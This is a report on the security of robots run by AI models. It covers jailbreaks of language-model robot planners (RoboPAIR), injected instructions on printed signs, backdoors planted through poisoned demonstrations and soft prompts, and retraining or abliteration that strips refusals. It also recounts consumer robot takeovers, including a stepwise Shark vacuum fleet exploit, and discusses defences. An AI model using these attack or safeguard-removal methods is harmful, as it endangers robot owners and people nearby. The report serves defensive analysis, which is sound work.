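| Hobby arm | Physical trial | Picking up the wrong object | 0% | 53% |
| OpenVLA | Simulation | Failed task | 24% | 100% with full access, 86% without |

The industrial arm often failed without any attack, so the patch accounts for 60 percentage points of the failures in one task and 50 in the other. The hobby arm picked up the wrong object in eight of 15 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 79%. An earlier method caused the same error in four of 15 runs, and with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

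None of these machines was a humanoid. A humanoid moves its head and body, so a patch may be in view only briefly or at an angle. It also has several cameras, but a patch doesn't have to be visible to all of them to affect the robot. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a patterned object cut a robot's success rate by 14% to 19% when it was visible to only one camera, and by 31% to 40% when it was visible to three.

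### Instructions to robots that run on language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people have found wordings, called jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, the first automated method for jailbreaking robots. One language model writes a request, the robot's model answers, and a third scores the answer for harmfulness. A fourth checks whether the robot could carry out the answer, because a chatbot jailbreak often produces only a description, or a command that the robot doesn't have. The first model uses the scores to improve its next request, for up to ten rounds.

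The researchers tried RoboPAIR on a self-driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner, and Unitree's Go2, which then used GPT-3.5. They had full access to the Nvidia model but could only speak to the Go2. They report that their attacks often had a 100% success rate, and describe the Go2 result as the first jailbreak of a commercially available robot. These models are now several generations old, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well current robots would resist.

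Later research has focused on attackers who are not the robot's user. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) compares two ways of inserting an instruction, by altering the task before the robot receives it and by leaving a written notice in the room. The tests were simulations, and the researchers added the notice's words directly to the model's input, as if the robot had read them perfectly, so they call their success rates an upper limit. Burbano and colleagues' vehicle tests with printed signs are stronger evidence, because a real camera had to capture the words.

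An attacker may also be able to change the messages a model sends and receives without changing the model. If a robot's language model runs on a distant server, someone who controls the connection can alter the sensor data on its way out or the commands on their way back, according to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026). In one of its examples, the attacker replaced the model's command with an order to continue cleaning. Encrypting the connection and checking who is at the other end help against this attack, but training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't.

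### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also put the unwanted behaviour into the model before the maker signs it. Developers usually build a robot policy by taking a general model of images and text and training it on recorded demonstrations, many of which come from people steering a robot by remote control. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a small share of poisoned demonstrations can plant a backdoor without harming the robot's normal work. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes one such attack, which makes a robot open its gripper whenever a particular trigger appears in view.

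Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) report in *ATAAT* that their backdoor produced the chosen behaviour more than 80% of the time after they poisoned 5% of the training data, which would be 500 demonstrations in a collection of 10,000. A stranger would find it hard to add that many unnoticed, but a company that supplies demonstrations could do it easily. *State Backdoor* (2026) notes that earlier attacks of this kind assumed access to the training process itself, which only an insider or a supplier would normally have.

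*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Binghamton University backdoor experiment with the plastic knife used a single industrial arm on a wheeled base, but *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) presents it as a test of a humanoid. IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, accepted *MuTRAP* for publication.

The researchers poisoned a soft prompt, a small set of extra numbers that the robot sends with each request to adapt a general large language model to its own work. About a tenth of the training examples contained made-up trigger words and the harmful plan that each word should produce. The researchers didn't alter the main model, which planned the robot's tasks, so an inspection of it would find nothing wrong.

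They tested the attack on seven language models. The models produced the harmful plan in 97% to 100% of cases when the request contained a trigger word, and behaved safely at least 99.4% of the time when it didn't. In a household simulation, the poisoned planners completed ordinary tasks about as often as clean ones, so a customer who tested the robot on everyday work would probably not notice the attack. These rates are for written plans. The researchers give no success rate for the knife scene, which was a staged demonstration with toy props.

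A maker could search for backdoors before signing a model, but many detection methods look for one trigger with an unusually strong effect. Al Nahian and colleagues planted as many as 20 triggers at once, and each still worked at least 98% of the time. They expect multiple triggers to make detection harder, but did not test them against a detector in their main experiments.

### Retraining that removes safeguards

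Someone who has a copy of a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, including the owner of a robot that runs on one. To install the altered model on a locked robot, the owner would also need root access or a way round its signature checks.

Several research groups have tried to train models so that their safeguards are hard to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, tested 21 open-weight language models, five of which had such defences. It used nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly the models complied with harmful requests, and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

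At least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model answered only 18% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Even harmless retraining weakened the safeguards, so an owner teaching a robot's language model a new job might remove some of them by accident.

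The defences did better against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the retraining to 64 steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, the Booster defence, with carefully chosen settings, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. But an owner with unlimited private time has no reason to stop after 64 steps. Developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands of steps, but in independent tests the best defences have lasted only several hundred. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

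Some attacks need no retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested defences against abliteration, which removes the part of a model's internal signals that leads to refusals. Developers had designed these defences assuming that attackers would have to retrain the model. TAR with an extra layer of protection resisted both retraining and abliteration better than the other defences did.

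Both studies tested language models that answer in text, not robot policies. Their results apply most directly to a robot whose language model plans its tasks and refuses dangerous ones. For a policy that controls joints, it is less clear what the training should protect, because the movement that cuts an apple can also cut a hand. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports a safety training method for robot policies that reduced a measure of unsafe behaviour by 57% on average compared with the strongest earlier method. The method remained fairly effective when the researchers disturbed the camera images, but that result does not show that it would resist deliberate retraining.

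An owner can also delete the maker's policy and install a different one, which no way of training the original can prevent.

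## Flaws found in robots already in use

A flaw in the cloud service behind a robot can let a stranger into thousands of robots, whereas an owner who installs his own policy changes only one. Since 2025, researchers have found serious flaws in vacuums, lawnmowers and robot dogs that customers had already bought. Most of these machines depend on a phone app and the maker's cloud in much the same way as humanoids do, and there are far more of them.

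### Five cases

The Go1 is a robot dog that Unitree sold before the Go2. In March 2025 Makris and Finisterre, who later found UniPwn, reported that it came with a remote-access service that Unitree had not told customers about. The service connected to another company's servers whenever the robot was online, and anyone with the right key could list the connected robots and control them. The pair counted about 1,900 robots that had connected at some point, some of them at universities. Unitree replied that a hacker had obtained the key illegally, and it shut the service down. Makris later told IEEE Spectrum that he couldn't tell whether Unitree introduced such weaknesses on purpose or through carelessness, and that both possibilities were equally bad.

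In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to write an app for steering his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. The app logged in to DJI's servers with his own vacuum's credentials, and about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded. He could have watched through their cameras and seen floor plans of their owners' homes. DJI's servers had checked that his credentials were genuine, but not which vacuum they belonged to.

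In May 2026 it became public that Yarbo's robot mowers all had the same root password. Anyone who recovered it from one mower could use it on any other Yarbo mower they could reach over a network. Because a mower has blades, an intruder could do more harm with it than with a robot vacuum.

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot of about 50 kilograms that armed forces and security teams use. Three Spanish researchers found that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), an intruder could then watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and trigger its emergency stop. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes two related flaws. One let a modified app join a live session without the operator noticing. The other let an attacker on the local network cut the operator off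 and keep him from regaining control, which would make an emergency stop in his app useless.

The fifth case concerns Shark vacuums, and is the clearest example of how access to one machine can become access to a fleet.

| Machine | Cause | Reach | What an intruder could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | Undisclosed remote-access service | About 1,900 robots had connected | Walk the robot, use its cameras | Unitree shut down the service |
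| DJI Romo | Servers did not check which vacuum a login belonged to | About 7,000 vacuums | Drive it, see and hear inside a home | On DJI's servers |
| Yarbo mower | One root password for all | Any mower the attacker could reach | Drive a machine with blades | Needs a change on each mower |
| Shark vacuum | Certificates with too many permissions | Other vacuums in the same cloud region | Drive it, and on some models use the camera | On Shark's servers |
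| Vision 60 | No login on the internal Wi-Fi | Robots within radio range | Steer a 50-kilogram robot, cut off its operator | None reported |

The two vacuums were the easiest to reach in large numbers and the least able to hurt anyone. The Vision 60 is much heavier, but an attacker has to be near it. If a humanoid's cloud service were badly protected, attackers could reach large numbers of the robots, as with the vacuums, and each could be at least as dangerous as a Vision 60.

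### From one vacuum to a whole region

Shark did not make the mistake of giving every vacuum the same key. Each one had its own digital certificate, which it used to identify itself to Shark's service on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud that many companies rent. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes how a researcher who calls himself tokay0 got from one certificate to other people's machines:

1. He bought two vacuums and extracted the certificate from one of them.
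2. He used the certificate to connect to the cloud, which accepted it because it was genuine.
3. The cloud then had to decide what the holder of this certificate was allowed to do. Shark should have limited each certificate to its own vacuum's messages, but it also allowed commands to other vacuums in the same AWS region, the group of data centres that served them.
4. He sent commands to his second vacuum and gained control of it. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

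To estimate how many other machines he could have reached, tokay0 watched one region for 24 hours. He saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, and about 674,000 of them gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He tested commands on no one else's vacuum, so the 674,000 figure estimates how many machines were exposed, not how many were hacked.

Separate keys stop an attack from spreading only if each key works on just one machine. Shark's vacuums had separate keys, but their permissions made any one key almost as useful to an attacker as a shared one. To attack the others, tokay0 needed physical possession of only one vacuum, which anyone could have bought in a shop.

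### Repairs on the server and in the robot

SharkNinja, the maker, says it "completely addressed" the problem, and tokay0 records the repair as finished on 20 July 2026. Owners didn't have to do anything. The commands passed through the cloud, so SharkNinja could block the attack there by changing the rule that decided which certificate could command which vacuum, without changing the vacuums' own software. DJI also repaired the Romo problem centrally, with two updates in February 2026.

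A firmware repair takes longer than a change on the server because each robot has to be switched on, connected and free to install it. If a maker has sold 100,000 robots and a fifth of those still vulnerable install the update each week, about 41,000 remain vulnerable after four weeks and about 11,000 after ten. A change on the server would protect all 100,000 on the first day.

Factory robots can take even longer to update, because someone has to decide to interrupt production. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes a 2026 flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs Universal Robots' industrial arms. The flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let anyone who could reach one of the software's network services run commands with full privileges, without logging in. Universal Robots released a corrected version, but each customer has to install it.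 Customers who delay are vulnerable only if they have switched the service on and an attacker can reach it through their network.

UniBLEed required fixes both in Unitree's cloud and on the robot itself. More than a month after Unitree fixed the cloud part, Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether owners could get the patches for the robot.

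Even after a server repair, anyone who had already copied a Wi-Fi password from a Shark vacuum could keep using it until the owner changed it. A server repair also doesn't help if the attack never passes through the maker's servers, as with the Vision 60. INCIBE's advisory on that robot says nobody has reported a solution. Ghost Robotics may have repaired the flaws since without INCIBE recording it, but its customers can't rely on that.

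### What a database of robot flaws can show

These five cases are famous, so they may not be typical. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) presented an earlier collection, on the grounds that a robot can't be safe for the people around it unless it is also secure against them.

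Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that VicOne, the company that staged the robot-dog demonstration with the flyer, helped to build the new database. Researchers from VicOne's laboratory organise the group's events, according to the group's entry on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests. VicOne calls the community's programme vendor-neutral, but it sells security products to robot makers and operators, so it benefits if they believe that robots are easy to attack. Others can check the public disclosures that the database draws on, but the group's judgements about them are harder to verify.

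Its first analysis covers data up to 16 November 2026:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could work over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| An attacker would have to touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robots: attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
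| Robots: possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 255 of the records are specific to robots, so the 79.1% mostly describes drones and AI software. Of the robot records, 128 describe flaws with no confirmed fix, and 167 describe flaws that an attacker can exploit without a login or a user's help. The two counts add up to 40 more than 255, so at least 40 records are in both groups. These are the most worrying, unless the makers have fixed the flaws without saying so.

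The percentages count records of flaws, so they don't show how many robots are affected. The Vision 60 has three records for flaws in one version of one app, while the single weakness in Shark's permissions may have exposed hundreds of thousands of machines. A maker that publishes its flaws will also have more records than one that doesn't, even if its robots are safer.

Only eight records involve touching the hardware, partly because of what researchers choose to test. They can test a network flaw at a desk, repeat the test cheaply and sometimes collect a bounty for reporting it. Taking apart an expensive robot is slower and may ruin it. If an owner opens his own robot and reads its memory, the maker may not consider this a vulnerability, because the owner was entitled to open it.

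Severity scores have a different weakness, which is that they include no separate item for what a machine might run into. In August 2026, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-66411* (2026) described a flaw in two of Ecovacs' DEEBOT PRO cleaning robots that lets an attacker connect and operate them without logging in. The flaw scored only 5.3 out of 10 because it was rated as exposing no private data, causing no interruption of service and having only a small effect on the system's integrity. The Robotic Hacking Community tried to fill this gap by judging which flaws could affect physical safety. It counted 81, but stresses that these are its own assessments, not proven attacks.

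### Malicious attacks

Most of these flaws show no public sign of criminal use. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no such evidence for the Shark vacuums, and TechRadar reports that the US agency CISA knew of no attacks using the PolyScope flaw when the details came out. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) lists exploitation of the main Vision 60 flaw as "none", but that entry dates from the day the flaw became public, so it can't show what happened afterwards. In July 2026 VicOne said it had tracked more than 20 public incidents and vulnerability disclosures involving robots and similar machines in 18 months. That total includes disclosures as well as incidents, so the number of real attacks could be much lower.

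However, strangers have attacked household robots. In May 2024, intruders took control of several Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in the United States, steering them and shouting racist abuse through their speakers. One owner, Minnesota lawyer Daniel Swenson, changed his password and restarted the vacuum, but it soon began moving and shouting again. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites. A four-digit PIN was also supposed to protect the camera, but researchers had shown in December 2023 that only the phone app checked it, so an intruder could bypass it by sending commands without the app.

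The attackers had no obvious way to make money from this, but people who enjoy frightening a family don't need a financial return. That supports the fourth claim, that an attacker will succeed and find the result worth the time and money spent. Trying stolen passwords also takes little of either, so the reward doesn't have to be large.

Attacks on other industrial machines suggest that the number of published flaws is a poor guide to which products get attacked. TechRadar's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* reports a study by the security company Securin of 236 suppliers to waterworks. Advantech had the most critical vulnerabilities, but none appeared on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Unitronics had only two relevant advisories, yet attackers got into at least 75 of its controllers between November 2023 and January 2024, mostly because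 they had default passwords or no password. If attackers of robots do the same, a shared password like Yarbo's could matter more than many subtle flaws.

No injuries have been documented in the known takeovers of humanoids. Researchers carried out UniPwn, UniBLEed and the Darknavy takeover as tests or demonstrations. The plastic-knife test that Koetsier presented as a humanoid nightmare involved neither a humanoid nor a real hand. *Hacking Embodied AI*, an analysis by Recorded Future, a company that tracks hackers, also treats large-scale harm from humanoids as a future possibility once businesses depend on them.

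That record is short and might miss a real case. If a humanoid fell on a worker, its operator would probably look for a mechanical fault or a software error first. An intruder with root access could also delete the logs of the intrusion.

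## Keeping unauthorised software out: the defences and how they have fared

Most known robot takeovers exploited mistakes that makers can avoid. But even a careful maker has to deliver its own software to thousands of robots while keeping everyone else's out. Phones, cars, computers and aircraft have used defences for this for years, and attackers have got round many of them.

### One update, from the signing key to the motors

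Suppose a maker has fixed a flaw in a humanoid's balance program. The maker calculates the new file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs the hash with its private key. The robot checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the file. An attacker who controls the owner's Wi-Fi or the download server therefore can't pass off a different file as the maker's.

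An attacker who has the private key can sign software that secure boot will accept. In 2024 the security firm Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models trusted a test key whose private half had leaked online, even though the key was labelled as not to be trusted. Cyber Security News' *CISA Releases Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot on Enterprise Devices* lists this mistake, known as PKfail, among the ways to bypass secure boot.

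After installation, secure boot checks the operating system and the balance program every time the robot starts. If an intruder has replaced one of these files, the robot will not run it after the next restart. This protection fails if the boot ROM has a flaw, as in the Nintendo Switch and several iPhones, or if an attacker can make the chip skip a check. A root of trust's own update process can also let unverified firmware in, as with the Caliptra flaw that Anthropic reported.

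Someone also has to set the checks up correctly. The NSA (2025) published guidance on this for ordinary computers, and Collins (2025), in *NSA Releases Guidance to Mitigate UEFI Secure Boot Vulnerabilities*, reports that the guidance covers misconfigurations as well as flaws. Some programs fall outside the checks by design. Secure boot might not have removed the program Laflamme planted on the Go2, because the robot is supposed to run actions its owner has added.

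The old balance program still has a genuine signature, so an attacker can reinstall it and exploit the flaw that the maker has just fixed. BlackLotus, malware that researchers analysed in 2023, did this on Windows computers by installing an old start-up program that Microsoft had signed. Eclypsium, which sells tools for checking firmware, warns that computers keep accepting such programs until someone updates the list of banned ones, which usually doesn't happen automatically.

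A stronger protection uses tiny fuses inside the chip. Once version 7 of the software starts successfully, the chip burns a fuse and from then on refuses to run version 6. Software can't restore a burnt fuse. Nintendo's Switch uses such fuses, but owners who exploited the flaw in its boot ROM could skip the check. Fuses also prevent owners from returning to version 6 if version 7 makes their robots stumble. A maker may therefore wait a few weeks before burning the fuse, which leaves the flaw in version 6 open to attack until then.

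In the last step, firmware passes from the main computer to the motor computer and the small controllers in the joints. If these accept any firmware the main computer sends, an intruder with root access to the main computer can rewrite them, as Miller and Valasek did with the unprotected chip in the Jeep. Each controller therefore needs its own copy of the public key to check the signature itself. Very small controllers may lack the memory for this, in which case they are only as secure as the computer that checks signatures for them.

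Remote attestation lets the maker or a hospital check which software version a robot is running. During start-up, each stage records the next stage's hash in a protected chip. A server sends the robot a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the recorded hashes. The random number prevents a hacked robot from reusing a report it made before the attack. The server compares the hashes with those of the maker's genuine releases and can reject a robot whose hashes don't match.

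An attacker who extracts the chip's key can forge these reports, as researchers did with Intel's server processors. Attestation also covers only the software the robot loaded, not what happened to that software afterwards. The memory flaw in UniBLEed lets an attacker change a running program without changing its file, so a robot hacked in this way could still send a correct report.

### Dividing the power to sign

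If one key can authorise any update, whoever steals it can reprogram every robot. Uptane, a design for cars that researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute released in 2017, divides this power. On a robot it would work as follows:

1. Engineers list the hash of every genuine software file and sign the list with keys that they keep offline.
2. An online server, called the director, chooses which of these files a particular robot should install, and signs its choice with a different key.
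3. The robot installs a file only if its hash appears in both lists.

The director's key is easier to steal because the server uses it all day. A thief with it can withhold updates or choose genuine files that don't work together, but can't add a file of his own. A thief with only the offline keys can list a malicious file, but the director will never send a robot the instruction to install it.

Uptane also gives each list four signing roles. The root role names the keys for the other three and can replace a stolen one. The targets role signs the hashes, and the snapshot role records which parts of the list belong together. The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of what is newest. If an attacker blocks new lists and keeps sending an old one, the robot will detect this when the statement expires, provided its clock is right.

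The maker can require more than one person's key for the most important roles. Suppose three people hold keys, any two can sign, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, a thief has about a 0.03% chance of getting at least two keys that year. The benefit mostly disappears if all three people keep their keys in the same office.

Uptane can't detect a backdoor that an insider adds before the engineers sign the file. It also protects only the update channel, so it would not have stopped UniPwn, which came in over Bluetooth.

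### Separate keys and authenticated messages

Each robot also needs unique secret keys to prove its identity. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) compares six commercial four-legged platforms. Boston Dynamics' Spot has separate keys in each robot, whereas Unitree's models have had flaws in credentials shared across the whole fleet. The comparison uses public documents and published flaws, so it doesn't show how long Spot would withstand a determined attacker.

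In the safest arrangement, each robot's chip generates its own key pair in the factory, and only the public key leaves the chip. The maker then has no database of private keys to steal. If someone extracts a key from one robot, the maker can block that robot alone, whereas blocking a shared key would cut off every customer. As Shark's vacuums showed, the maker must also limit what each key can do.

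Programs inside the robot also need to identify themselves to one another. DDS, the usual middleware for ROS 2, can give each program a certificate that proves its identity and a signed permission file that lists the channels it may read from or send to. It can also encrypt the messages. ROS 2 leaves these features off by default, and researchers found the G1's programs exchanging unencrypted messages.

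Setting this up is laborious. Earlier security features left developers with too much to keep track of, so *SROS2* (2022) presents tools for creating the keys and files.

### Tests of secure ROS 2

In 2022, Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, looked for flaws in these features. They turned the parts of ROS 2 that handle communication into a mathematical model and had a program search it for states that broke any of six security rules. One rule was that a program's permissions must always match those that the system's owner had set. They assumed that the attacker already controlled one robot in a group, and found four flaws in three versions of ROS 2:

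- After the owner withdraws a permission, the attacker's robot can go back to its old permission file, which still has a valid signature.
- A program keeps its old permissions until it restarts, so the attacker can simply not restart it.
- By default, some messages carry a signature but no encryption, which reveals which programs communicate with each other.
- Permission files in official examples contained details of other programs' permissions.

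The first flaw resembles the reinstallation of old firmware. In a simulated airport, Deng and colleagues showed that a cleaning robot kept its permissions from every area it had worked in and could then close automatic doors in front of other robots. ROS 2's developers responded with instructions for cancelling old certificates by hand, but had no complete automatic solution when the paper came out. The search method was not designed to find every flaw.

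Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, tested what happens when an attacker steals a program's keys. They used a small self-driving vehicle on a course with four stop signs. Without keys, an attacker on the same network could not see the protected channels. But a tampered software package had copied the keys as the owner created them, and with these the attacker could send false messages that the security features couldn't distinguish from the owner's. These made the vehicle brake for no reason, accelerate suddenly or fail to stop at a sign.

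Sakib and colleagues also write that developers often switch the protection off because it slows communication. Kim (2018), in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, measured this slowdown on wired and wireless networks and warned that poorly chosen settings could make it significant. Delays matter in a legged robot because, by Sabouri's figures, it adjusts its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, which leaves one to ten milliseconds for each adjustment.

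The time encryption takes depends heavily on what the robot encrypts. For example, a processor that encrypts a gigabyte a second needs about a microsecond for a one-kilobyte command to the joints, a thousandth of the shortest balance cycle. An uncompressed high-definition picture of 6.2 megabytes takes about six milliseconds, so encrypting 30 pictures a second would take up 19% of the processor's time. Identity checks and extra copying add to these figures. A maker can therefore probably protect the commands that move the robot, even if encrypting all its video would take too much processing time.

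These results may not apply to every new robot, because Zenoh, an alternative to DDS, has had the highest level of official support in ROS 2 since 2025 (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware*).

### The helicopter that a red team could not take over

The best evidence that software can resist skilled attackers comes from the seL4 kernel and a helicopter that used it. According to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a computer-checked proof shows that the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of C code always behave as the specification predicts. It also shows that if a developer sets the access rules correctly, a program can never gain more access than the rules allow or change data that the rules put off limits. A further proof shows that a program can't read another's data without permission, except through clues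 in the timing.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the kernel in a programme called HACMS. In 2013 a red team of professional hackers hired by DARPA broke into the original software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The team could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

The engineers then rebuilt the software around two computers. The flight computer flew the helicopter, and the mission computer handled the camera and the radio link to the ground. According to *Formal Methods at Scale*, by Fisher, the programme's founding manager, the mission computer ran seL4, which divided it into two partitions. One partition held the security-critical programs, including the only connection to the flight computer. The other ran Linux and the camera software, and the red team could install its own code there.

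Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the attackers also had the design documents, the source code and the results of the engineers' own analysis. An article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website says that the attackers had six weeks and failed to break out of their partition or disrupt the helicopter's operation. In February 2017 the engineers staged attacks during a flight, using malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely. DARPA (2025) writes that two test pilots were on board, while Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, who never touched the controls.

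Six weeks is a short test. A team that needed two weeks on average to break into a system, with a constant hazard rate, would still fail in six weeks about 5% of the time (e^(−6/2) ≈ 0.05). The red team also worked before AI models could search code for flaws. The proof is stronger evidence than the failed attack because it covers every program an attacker might run in the Linux partition, however long the attacker spends writing it.

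But the proof covers only the kernel. The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system that had no such proof, and the engineers relied on the mission computer to shield it. They also assumed that anyone with a legitimate operator's identity could give any order, including one to crash. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no straightforward defence against someone who stole that identity, and that an attacker could always jam the radio. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another kind of attack that threatens the HACMS approach, and proposes combining isolation with software that monitors the drone in flight. A humanoid's closest equivalent to the ground station is its maker's cloud, and seL4 would not stop an order from a cloud server that had failed to check who owned the robot.

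The method is also labour-intensive. The original proof took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. At the same rate, proving the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines correct would take more than 90,000 person-years.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the processor works as its manual describes, that the start-up code is correct, and that attached devices can't bypass the kernel and write directly to memory. It also assumes that the specification describes what people want.

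In January 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit the way modern processors work ahead:

1. To save time, the processor carries out instructions before it knows whether the program needs them or has permission to run them.
2. If it guessed wrong, it throws the results away.
3. The data it fetched remains in its cache, a small and very fast memory, so anyone who needs the same data again gets it sooner.
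4. An attacker's program can time its own memory accesses and work out what the discarded instructions read.

On many Intel processors, an ordinary program could use Meltdown to read the operating system's memory. The seL4 proof was mathematically correct, but its description of the hardware left out this behaviour. The seL4 developers had already excluded timing from the proof about secrecy, and they later added protection against Meltdown on Intel chips.

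Neither attack lets a program change another program's data, so the proof that programs can't alter each other still holds. But a stolen key would let the attacker send orders that appear genuine. Another hardware fault, Rowhammer, directly threatens that proof, because repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. In 2015 Google researchers used this to take full control of a Linux computer. A robot maker that adopts seL4 therefore has to check the processor and memory as well, and find out which proofs apply to its chip. In Klein and colleagues' account, the kernel ran on several families of processors, but the complete set of proofs covered only one.

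### Memory-safe languages

A maker can remove one large class of flaws by writing its programs in a memory-safe language such as Rust, without proving anything about them. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, or keep using memory after giving it up. The compiler for a memory-safe language rejects most code that could do this, or adds checks that stop the program first. The HACMS engineers similarly wrote new flight software for a small test drone in Ivory, a language they had designed to rule out such mistakes.

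Google has written much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages since 2019. In *Rust in Android* (November 2025), it reported how the share of vulnerabilities due to memory mistakes had changed:

| Year | Share of Android's vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | under 20% |

Google had earlier reported that the number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the smaller share was not only due to other kinds of flaw becoming more common. It had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release, compared with about 1,000 per million lines in its C and C++ code. People have had much longer to search the older code, so the gap may narrow.

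Google got these results without rewriting most of its old code. It estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, because people have already found many of its flaws. A robot maker would therefore gain most by using a memory-safe language for new programs and for those that handle data from strangers, such as the Bluetooth service.

Rust would not have prevented UniPwn, which exploited a shared key and an unchecked password field. UniBLEed's Bluetooth route to root access had four steps, and only the last relied on a memory mistake. But the attacker needed all four, so preventing that mistake would have blocked the route.

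### Signatures that have to outlast the robot

The method for checking signatures is part of the boot ROM, which no update can change. If someone learns to forge that kind of signature, secure boot will accept their software as the maker's own. The method therefore has to remain secure until the last robot that relies on it is retired.

This is why the NSA gave special attention to firmware in its advice of December 2026, which followed the discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the agency told operators of national security systems to prioritise quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust, plan to replace hardware where necessary, and choose equipment with enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. The Block reports the NSA's warning that buyers who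 leave out quantum-resistant protection may later have to pay for new hardware.

The advice doesn't bind makers of household robots, but the same dates affect them. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST plans to discourage the older public-key methods after 2030 and rule them out under its standards after 2035. Past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years. A company that buys a humanoid at the end of 2026 and keeps it for eight years would use it for four years after the end of 2030. Before buying, it could ask whether the start-up process can accept the new signatures without the device being replaced, a question from official guidance described in ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA, ASD Issue Vendor PQC Readiness Questions*.

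The new signatures take up more space. The NSA's list includes ML-DSA-87, according to UA.News' *National Security Agency outlines six steps for transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Its signatures are 4,627 bytes long, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra size won't matter on a robot's main computer, but it might on a small joint controller.

ML-DSA also depends on structured lattices, in which Anthropic said it had lost some confidence. For firmware, the NSA's standards also permit LMS and XMSS, two older methods that depend only on the strength of a hash function. A maker that chooses either method needs a reliable record of the one-time keys it has used, because reusing one can let an attacker forge signatures. Sony made a similar mistake with the PlayStation 3.

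### Locks that keep the owner out

Secure boot blocks unapproved software whether an owner is trying to repair his robot or a thief is trying to alter it. If the maker also requires approved parts, an independent workshop may be unable to replace a motor controller. Owners also depend on the maker for security fixes, and cannot get them elsewhere if it stops issuing them.

This happened to owners of Moxie, a small robot for children. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its cloud. It then issued a final update that let owners connect their robots to their own servers. Embodied was in the best position to provide this update because it controlled the robots' software, but another failing company might not have the time or money to do the same.

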